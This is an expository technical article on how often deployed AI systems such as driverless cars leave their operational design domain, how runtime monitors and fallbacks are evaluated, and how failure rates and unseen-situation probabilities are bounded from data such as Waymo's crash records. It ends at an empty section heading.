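# Estimating How Often Deployed AI Systems Meet Unforeseen Conditions, and Testing Their Fallbacks in Advance

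## Design envelopes, unforeseen conditions and fallbacks

An AI system's design envelope is the range of conditions for which its makers built and tested it. A driverless taxi's envelope may be certain streets in reasonable weather, while the envelope of software that warns hospital staff of sepsis may be the patients and record-keeping habits of a few hospitals. Deployed systems eventually meet other conditions, and engineers usually prepare for this by adding a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks for signs that the system has left its envelope. The fallback is what the system does when it can no longer operate normally, such as stopping, requesting help from a person or switching to a simpler controller. Safety depends on how often the system leaves its envelope and on whether the monitor and fallback then work. Both are hard to establish before deployment because the conditions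 that matter are largely missing from the tests.

### Drawing the envelope

Driving rules define this idea most exactly, calling it the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS stands for automated driving system. The manufacturer sets the limits, and the vehicle must be able to recognise conditions such as rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the category of road. When the vehicle reaches a limit, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may leave this stable, stopped state (the "minimal risk condition") only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

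Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, put this into set theory. Describe a vehicle's surroundings by a list of attributes A₁, …, Aₙ, where each attribute Aᵢ takes its values from a set Dᵢ. The operational domain is then every possible combination of values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, and the ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy a written specification. Shakeri's example joins three statements:

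road type = motorway, and pedestrian present = false, and speed up to 60 km/h

Monitoring the ODD means measuring the current values and checking whether every statement is true. A pedestrian on the motorway makes the second statement false, which puts the car outside its ODD.

None of those three statements covers smoke. Shakeri describes a convention called the "permissive assumption", under which the system may operate at any value of an attribute that the specification leaves out. A motorway under thick smoke therefore satisfies the specification even if nobody tested the car in smoke, and a monitor that only checks the specification will raise no alarm. Under this convention, the written envelope is larger than the tested one because it includes all the conditions nobody thought to mention.

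An envelope is harder to define for a language model. Suppose a retailer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions, in English, about orders and returns. The specification in Shakeri's form could be "language = English" and "topic = orders or returns". Software can check the language fairly reliably. But a customer may write that a late parcel contained her insulin, which concerns both an order and a medical emergency, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that message is inside the envelope. No instrument can settle the question the way a rain gauge measures rainfall, because any software that classifies the topic makes errors of its own. The meaning of a message also depends on earlier messages in the conversation. So some messages are clearly inside the assistant's envelope, but the envelope has no sharp boundary.

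A general-purpose model has almost no design envelope. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that this lack had made the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate, because they have so many applications. She compared them with aircraft, which regulators certify by testing a particular design against specific requirements; they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which would describe, among other things, the field of application, the people involved and the ways into the system. This narrows the problem but does not produce a threshold for when a system has left its envelope, because her categories are labels such as "law" and "human health", and one conversation can involve several of them.

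Even where sensors can measure the conditions, someone has to choose which ones define the operational design domain (ODD). Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand, early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that this becomes harder as systems grow more complex. The paper offers a method for deriving the ODD from recorded data instead, though the resulting ODD can reflect only what the records contain.

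### Four kinds of departure

People call conditions "unexpected" in at least four senses, and each needs different evidence. The European Commission's definition of "critical scenarios" mixes some of these senses. It includes both unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability and heavy rain, which is neither unexpected nor improbable in much of Europe.

Heavy rain is usually a listed limit. The designers know that rain degrades the sensors, so they set a maximum. Weather records show roughly how often rain will exceed it. When it does, a sensor can detect this, and the system makes its planned safe stop.

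A listed condition can also turn out to be more extreme or rarer than the designers assumed. For example, they might have planned for the car ahead to brake at up to 6 m/s², and one day it brakes at 8. Or the condition might be so rare that the test fleet met it only twice, so nobody really knows how well the system copes. Past data still help here, because milder cases of the same condition give some idea of how quickly frequency falls as severity rises.

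Unanticipated conditions are those that nobody listed. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) opens with a television picture from Japan in 2011 of motorists meeting a tsunami wave on the road, making U-turns and driving away. A carmaker's list of hazards could easily omit that situation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) explains that designers cannot model an aspect of the environment that they do not know about, so they have to rely on expectations about what could happen.

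Finally, a system's surroundings can change enough to make old test results unrepresentative, even if no single event looks unusual. Suppose a homework website adopts a chat assistant, and the share of its users who are children rises from 2% to 40%. Each message may resemble one that the testers saw, but the average error rate from the tests no longer applies to the service. The system can also cause such a change itself, for example if drivers learn that driverless cars always give way and start to cut in front of them. The term "context change" covers both this case and shifts that take a system outside its envelope. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system outside its envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong. They note that current runtime monitors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs were not designed to detect an outdated model.

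Which of these categories a condition falls into depends on the designers' choices. If a carmaker set a maximum rainfall, a downpour above that maximum exceeds a listed limit. The same downpour is an extreme case of a listed condition if the carmaker approved its car for all rain.

### Why no list is complete

Marron and colleagues give five reasons why unlisted conditions will always occur. People will invent new objects after the system is built, and its owners may not install the updates that deal with them. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, trusting, for example, that a person nearby will help. A successful product spreads to places its developers never studied. Conditions combine in exponentially many ways, too many for any testing tool to go through. Attackers search for weaknesses, which are by definition things the developers did not prepare for.

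The argument from combinations seems the hardest to rebut. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,048,576 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. A team can list every condition and still never have considered the combination that occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also treats a complete enumeration of driving situations as impossible, and says test cases should instead cover the essential scenarios of the design. The point about cost gives weaker support to the claim about unlisted conditions, because developers did anticipate any event they thought of and set aside.

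A maker can respond by narrowing the envelope. A parking system that works at walking pace in one known garage will meet fewer foreign customs and fewer combinations than a city taxi, but it will still meet new kinds of vehicle, and perhaps vandals. The conclusion still holds, but its importance varies greatly between systems. Marron and colleagues show that some unlisted encounters will occur, but they give no rate, so there could be one a day or one a century.

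Marron and colleagues think systems can still be prepared for unforeseen conditions. They suggest general rules in place of specific ones, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", with the details left to the setting. A car on a highway would reduce speed, while a delivery robot on a factory floor would stop at once. They also suggest that a robot could prod an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box, or call for help. These proposals come from a position paper and have no experiments behind them. Such fallbacks are useful because they need no list of causes, though they do need some signal that something is wrong. Marron and colleagues call a thing "unexpected" if the system has no concept for it, or has the concept but cannot match the thing to it at run time, so even an ordinary bicycle can be unexpected if the software fails to recognise it.

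### From encounter to unhandled case

A system can leave its envelope without causing an accident. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should consider how competently the whole robot operates under unfamiliar inputs, whereas much machine-learning research studies the learned model in isolation. For a system with a monitor and a fallback, a short formula connects the parts. It starts with the encounter rate, which is the number of times per unit of exposure that the system meets conditions outside its envelope. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as hours, miles or messages.

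unhandled rate = encounter rate × (1 − p × q)

Here p is the probability that the monitor notices an encounter, and q is the probability that the fallback works once the monitor has triggered it. For example, if a vehicle has 2 encounters per 10,000 hours, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the system handles 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them. The remaining 14.5% amount to 0.29 unhandled encounters per 10,000 hours, or one in about 34,500 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each on the road for ten hours a day, would have about two unhandled encounters a week.

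Most of the 0.29 comes from the monitor, which misses 0.20 encounters per 10,000 hours, while fallback failures account for the other 0.09. With these figures, a perfect monitor would leave only 0.10 unhandled, compared with 0.20 for a perfect fallback. An unhandled encounter does not always end in harm, since the road may happen to be empty.

The formula does not account for false alarms. A monitor that triggered the fallback on every trip would have p = 1 but make the vehicle useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore scores a monitor on three quantities: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and the loss of availability. The remaining hazard roughly corresponds to the 0.29. Needless interventions can also be dangerous, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes overzealous guards among the things that can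 make a wider system unsafe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a small allowance for false alarms in automated parking. If a brief error in locating itself makes a car appear to leave its ODD, the car may continue its trip once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

The value of q deserves as much suspicion as the value of p. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it cannot choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in less hazardous conditions. Someone has to make that choice in advance and verify it. Whether a fallback works also depends on where the system is when the fallback begins. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, for example, whereas a car can usually pull over. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does not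 assume that a "catch-all" fallback exists. Its method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, and slightly alters normal operation so that the system always stays within reach of a set of safe recovery states.

### When one condition weakens everything

If p is the share of real encounters that the monitor detects, and q is the share of those in which the fallback works, then p times q is by definition the share in which both happen. But nobody knows those shares beforehand. Developers measure p and q in tests, often separately and in conditions they could arrange, then apply the results to encounters that may be quite different.

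Dense fog takes a car that relies on cameras outside its envelope. It also spoils the images the monitor uses to judge visibility, and it makes a roadside stop riskier because drivers behind see the stationary car late. If all the encounters are with dense fog, and the monitor notices only 50% of them and the fallback works in 80% of those, the same 2 encounters per 10,000 hours leave 2 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.80) = 1.2 unhandled cases, about four times the earlier figure. The test results of 90% and 95% could both have been correct for clear weather.

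The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a problem of this type in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is in the component that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. In March 2026 Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency had escalated the inquiry, which by then covered 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or alerted the driver only at the last moment, though an investigation is not a finding of fault. The fallback here is a human driver, so a late warning damages both terms of the product, because the driver has no time to act on it even though the monitor has technically worked.

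Experiments on automated landing support the same conclusion. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined several monitors for a vision system that guides aircraft to a runway, including one that checks the ODD and one that looks for inputs unlike the training data. On ordinary test images, the monitors' safety gains nearly added up, but availability fell further as monitors were added. On corrupted images, a monitor that had performed strongly on the ordinary ones no longer did. A single figure for p is therefore of limited use unless the test conditions are reported with it.

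In a fleet, one event can put many systems in trouble at once, a problem known as common cause. A power cut in San Francisco did this to Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025. An average of two unhandled cases a week can mean two every week, or about a hundred on one evening each year. If the fallback is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle, a team that easily manages two requests may fail at a hundred. The value of q then depends on how many other vehicles need the fallback at that moment, which testing one vehicle at a time will not reveal.

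### Exchangeability

Estimating these quantities from past data requires an assumption that connects the past to the future. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that future cases arise in the same way as past ones, so a sequence of outcomes has the same probability in any order. For example, last month's trips and next month's trips are exchangeable if, after someone removed the dates from their records and shuffled them, nothing in the records would help a reader sort them back into months. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence because it allows all the trips to share a hidden defect, for instance, so that a failure on one is a reason to expect failures on others.

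Suppose we record the hardest braking on each of 999 trips. If the next trip is exchangeable with them and no two values tie, each of the 1,000 trips is equally likely to contain the hardest braking of all. The chance that the next trip breaks the record is therefore 1 in 1,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the car then moves to a city where people drive more aggressively, the new trips are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is wrong.

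Rain above a listed limit and unusually hard braking can both fit the exchangeability assumption, provided that climate and traffic stay much as they were. Only some unanticipated conditions fit it. Odd combinations of familiar things were occurring at some low rate all along, so past data can help estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not yet appeared. But an object invented next year was not part of the process that produced the data. An attacker is a worse problem, because he may study the system's record and choose situations missing from it. A change that makes old test results unrepresentative is itself a failure of exchangeability.

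Collecting more data from before a change will not fix that failure, because even ten million miles of it describe only the conditions before the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the monitor can also go out of date when sensors degrade or the operating environment shifts. This is one reason to keep measuring after release. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum in June adopted the first global regulations for such vehicles, which require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously in service and to report it.

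## What miles driven without a failure can show

Suppose a driverless fleet covers a million miles without injuring anyone. Its injury rate is probably low, but not necessarily zero. A fleet that injured someone every two million miles on average would still have a 61% chance of injuring no one in its first million. The clean record does put an upper limit on the plausible rate, because above some rate a million miles without an injury would be very unlikely.

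Counting miles driven without a failure is the simplest way to estimate a failure rate from service data, and it works even when nobody has listed the possible causes of failure. It does not measure how often a car meets unforeseen conditions, though. A car that left its design envelope every day and stopped safely each time would have the same injury record as one that never left it.

### The rule of three

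Let p be the probability of an injury on any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without an injury is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the ceiling, set this to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Zero events in n exposures therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For a million miles without an injury, the bound is 3 injuries per million miles. A fleet with a higher rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Claiming a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound would require some prior belief about the rate. A single injury would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

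The independence assumption can fail badly. If the main danger is a fault that stops every car in a city at once, then 1,000 cars running for 100 days provide only about 100 exposures to it, however many miles they cover. The bound on the rate of such faults is then 3 per 100 days, or about one every 33 days.

### RAND's calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, a US research institute. They wrote the formula as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the level of confidence and R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure. Rearranged, it gives the number of clean miles needed:

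n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that (R = 1 − 0.0000000109, C = 0.95, n = 275 million). With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take 12.5 years.

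That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, and even a very safe fleet could easily have one. At one-fifth of the human fatality rate, a fleet would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 55% chance of none. Once deaths occur, the required mileage grows quickly. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. An 80% chance of demonstrating that the cars are safer than people would take 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were 5% safer.

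*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, from RAND and from the companies Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection barely affects the 11 billion figure, because even the safer fleet would kill about 99 people over that distance. It matters more for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers, because a handful of deaths might be enough data to show that it is safer. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which does not use the normal distribution.

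Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock's minimum falls to 3.9 million miles without one. For reported crashes, the minimum is 1.6 million. For deaths, they concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before putting the cars on sale.

### The driverless record by late 2026

Waymo has now driven about as far as RAND's minimum. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo's June post (2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed 275 million in July. RAND's point about testing before release still stands, because Waymo was already running a commercial service when it drove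 these miles.

The evidence on deaths is less clear. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. It counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. That is about 3 crashes against an expected 58, excluding any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. The upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were.

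Whether either figure beats human drivers depends on which drivers are used for comparison. RAND's 1.09 counts deaths rather than crashes, on every kind of road in the United States. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied human drivers in four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. They found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate below that would take only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

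Later fatal crashes will count against the record no matter who caused them, because the human benchmark also ignores fault. Dallas police said a man died in August after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's rate is based on about 183 crashes, which gives it a margin of error of roughly 14% by RAND's formula. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and counted the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars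 had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because its cars are sometimes empty, as they were in 31 of the 64 crashes.

Deaths may not have fallen by the same 82%, because reductions vary by type of crash and fatal crashes may be a different mix of types from minor ones. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

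California's regulator wants to count even more common events. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes a plan to drop the yearly reports of "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over from the software. Companies would instead report hard braking, stranded vehicles and certain system failures. These happen often enough to give an estimate within weeks, but someone would still have to show that their frequency rises and falls with that of injuries.

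### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argued in general terms that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one contributor said RAND's conclusion was similar to that of the two papers.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, assumed that software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls, should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. They argued that if engineers test the software as a black box, looking only at whether it fails, the test must last at least as long as the interval between failures they want to prove. By the rule of three, the test would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

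They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it is found and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but nobody has checked such extrapolations at rates this low. The second is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, and independently, both would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that two programs fail independently would take as much testing as the method was meant to save.

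Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person could reasonably believe after a clean run. Suppose that person starts with no opinion, treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that density gives

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a year without a failure justifies only even odds on a second year without one. More confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or a mathematical proof about the code. Littlewood and Strigini considered these kinds of evidence and thought none strong enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

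Some of these premises are weaker for cars. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for human drivers is 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, a target about 270 times less strict than the one for aircraft. A commercial fleet also accumulates more driving time than any test programme could. At the same average speed, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours.

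The assumption that all the miles come from one unchanging system is harder to satisfy. Waymo pools its miles across software and hardware versions because splitting them would leave too few for each comparison. Its bound therefore describes an average over these versions, and applying it to next month's software means assuming that the new version is no worse. The same shortage of miles makes it hard to check whether a repair worked by counting later events.

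### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers already have some confidence in a driverless car before its release, because they have inspected the design, run simulations and driven it on test tracks. To use that confidence, ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and most of its shape would be guesswork. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a belief that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than ε". It then considers every distribution consistent with that belief and reports the one that gives the least confidence given the data. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) summarises the method before criticising it.

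For example, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the fleet's death rate is no higher than ε = 0.109 per 100 million miles, a tenth of the human rate. The assessor wants to establish the weaker claim that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death.

The least favourable distribution has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly ε, because among the rates the assessor believes in, that one makes a clean record least likely and so gains least from it. The other 10% goes just above 1.09. A lower rate would satisfy the claim, while a much higher one would probably have caused a death already. A clean record has probability e^(−0.109) = 0.897 at the first point and e^(−1.09) = 0.336 at the second, so the confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is

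(0.9 × 0.897) / (0.9 × 0.897 + 0.1 × 0.336) = 96%

An assessor who began only 50% sure would reach 73% on the same record. To reach 95%, the first assessor needs 76 million clean miles and the second needs 300 million, more than RAND's minimum. The method can greatly reduce the driving required, but the reduction comes from the engineers' prior belief, and the calculation doesn't test whether that belief was justified.

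The belief must also concern a lower accident rate than the claim. If both concern the same rate, the two points coincide and a clean record adds no confidence. In one of Popov's examples, an assessor is 2.8% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 per 1,000 miles, and is still 2.8% confident after 500 clean miles. Two accidents in those 500 miles would cut that confidence to about one in a million. This is because the least favourable distribution then gives the good version of the car an accident rate near zero, and such a car would hardly ever have two accidents so soon. Popov regards this sensitivity as extreme, and it makes the method hard to use for cars that have had any accidents.

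### A mile is not always the same mile

All these calculations treat every mile as equivalent. In *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) imagine a car that drives safely for one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square at six on a weekday evening. With 90% confidence, the bound on its fatality rate is 90 million deaths per 100 million miles. The bound would be the same if the car had driven the route on empty streets at three in the morning. They instead propose using recorded speeds and distances to map the situations in which a car has operated safely, then bounding the chance that it leaves them.

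Popov, who works at City St George's, University of London, makes a related objection to black-box assessment. He divides the design envelope into operating conditions, such as motorway or city streets in dry or wet weather, and writes the overall accident rate as a weighted sum:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the accident rate in condition i, and wᵢ is the share of miles driven in it. A mile driven in condition i updates the belief about pᵢ but not about the other rates, and all the miles together update the belief about the shares.

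Driving without an accident can raise the estimated accident rate if more of the driving than expected was in dangerous conditions. In an invented example with five conditions, the most dangerous has an expected rate of 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles and is expected to make up 10% of the driving. Five cars then cover 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. The expected rate falls in all five conditions, but the overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles because the expected share of driving in the most dangerous condition rises to 23%. If the expected shares had not changed, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

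Under a method that assumes one rate for all miles, a clean record never lowers confidence. Before the 500 miles, the confidence that the rate was at most 2 per 1,000 was 41%. Popov's model lowers it to 36%. He reports 54% for CBI, but his calculation applies the 41% to a rate of 1 per 1,000 instead of 2. With that corrected, CBI stays at 41%, which is still more optimistic than his model.

The example depends on treating test miles as evidence of how people will use the cars. A company that deliberately tests its cars in storms will learn how they handle storms, but it won't make storms more common. It seems better to base each condition's share of driving on the expected service, so that miles without a failure can only raise confidence in the cars' safety. Popov's assumption that miles in one condition are no evidence about the others is too strict, as he acknowledges, because one faulty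 component can cause accidents in several conditions. But the black-box method's opposite assumption, that a mile on a quiet motorway is as informative about a wet city centre as about motorways, seems harder to defend.

Records kept by condition can also be reused when the mix of conditions changes. If the rates pᵢ stay the same and only the shares change, the overall rate can grow by at most the largest factor by which any one share has grown. For example, a fleet with 270 million clean miles, 10% of them in rain, has a bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In a city where 30% of driving is in rain, the bound triples to 3.3. To bring it back to 1.1, the company needs another 54 million clean miles, all in rain, but does not need to repeat its dry miles.

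The method does not work when a condition is entirely new. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Going from no snow to 5% snow is an infinite increase, so the old record puts no bound on the new failure rate. The same problem applies to situations nobody has yet seen, and estimating their total share takes other methods.

### From one city to another

Waymo has had no crash causing serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The rule of three gives an upper confidence limit on the rate of such crashes in each of those three areas separately.

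| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | 95% upper bound (crashes per million miles) | Human benchmark (crashes per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

*Miles and benchmarks from Waymo; the bounds are 3 divided by the miles.*

Los Angeles passes easily and Austin passes narrowly. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record, so the case that the fleet is safer than that in Atlanta still relies on data from the other cities.

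Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which suggests that a similar American city would also see a large improvement, though of uncertain size. For predicting results in a new city, the 271 million miles amount to a sample of only five cities. If a sixth city were exchangeable with those five, it would have a one-in-six chance of showing a smaller reduction than any of them. The real chance is probably higher, because companies choose where to launch and have good reason to leave the hardest places until later. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

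The human crash rate also depends on the mix of driving conditions. In San Francisco, human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries, which explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman warns against the reverse error of comparing self-driving cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

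A system can also meet new conditions without moving to a new city. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets because its freeway mileage is still small. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. No number of failure-free miles on city streets could have bounded the rate of those incidents, because none of those miles ran through a freeway construction zone.

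## Estimating the share of situations not yet seen

A log of past trips contains some information about the situations missing from it. If many situations in the log occurred only once, there are probably many others that have not occurred yet. If every situation occurred dozens of times, few are probably missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. The Good–Turing formula estimates the missing mass, the total probability of these unseen kinds:

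missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations, and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) mention, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, that the formula can be understood by leaving out one observation at a time. If a trip is removed from the log and no remaining trip is of the same kind, it would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. When each trip is left out in turn, the ones that turn out to be new are exactly those whose kind occurred once, so their share is f₁/n. If the next trip arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its chance of being new is also about f₁/n.

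Suppose a company sorts 10,000 logged trips into kinds, and 60 kinds occur only once. The missing mass is about 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If the company's fleet makes 50,000 trips a day, about 300 of them would be of kinds not in the log. Some of those 300 may be of the same kind, and the daily number will fall as the company adds new trips to the log.

### How wrong the estimate can be

On average, the formula gives exactly the missing mass of a log with one observation fewer. This makes its bias at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points in the example. Random error is larger. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the expected squared error is approximately

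(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

where f₂ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. If the company's log has 25 of those, the square root of this expression is about 0.1 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 0.4% and 0.8%, or 200 to 400 trips a day.

*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that the estimator's largest possible mean squared error is about 0.608/n. For 10,000 trips, this means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. This worst case occurs when there are about 11,700 equally common kinds of situation. The kinds not yet seen then make up 43% of the probability, so an error of 0.8 points hardly matters. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error. In the example, that would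 reduce the typical error by only about a tenth.

Small missing masses are harder to estimate in relative terms. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no formula can guarantee a small percentage error for every distribution. Their proof uses pairs of distributions in which the probability falls quickly from one kind to the next. Both distributions in a pair can produce the same data even though the missing mass of one is 40% larger than that of the other, so any formula would give the same estimate for both. Good–Turing becomes accurate in relative terms if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare kinds share a substantial part of the probability.

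A drawback of heavy tails is that the missing mass shrinks slowly. Suppose that the second most common kind of situation is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. A log of 10,000 trips would leave about 0.7% of the probability missing, and reducing that to 0.07% would take a million trips. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with a heavy tail, developers may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards before release.

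### Blind-spot mass

A kind of trip that has occurred once is no longer missing, but one trip is very little evidence of how the system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a paper from April 2026, therefore proposed counting states with too little data as well as those with none. A state here is a kind of situation, such as walking with the sensor at a certain angle. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states that occur fewer than τ times in n observations:

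B_n(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N_n(x) < τ

P(x) is the probability of state x in service, and N_n(x) is the number of times x occurs in the data. Setting τ = 1 gives the missing mass.

Engineers choose τ according to the reliability they want, and can use the rule of three to do so. For example, a system must handle about 150 independent test cases in a state without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below 2%, which suggests τ = 150. Five cases without an error show only that the rate is below about 45%.

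Pal and colleagues applied their measure to three datasets. Two came from wearable motion sensors whose software recognises what the wearer is doing. One of these was private and had 1,674 five-second recordings of 12 activities, including walking, climbing stairs and falling. The other was 1,533 recordings of two people doing 14 activities, taken from the public dataset PAMAP2. The third was a public sample of 275 hospital admissions from the MIMIC-IV database. They defined each admission's state as the first four characters of its main diagnosis code.

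Pal and colleagues defined the states for PAMAP2 in three ways. Activity alone gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the chest sensor in six bins gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement in three bins gave 78. The blind-spot mass grew with each refinement. When they tried much finer bins for the private dataset, 94.9% of the probability was in states with fewer than five recordings. The figure for the hospital admissions was also 94.9%. They concluded that poor coverage of this kind is a general property of deployed machine learning.

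### Where the 95% comes from

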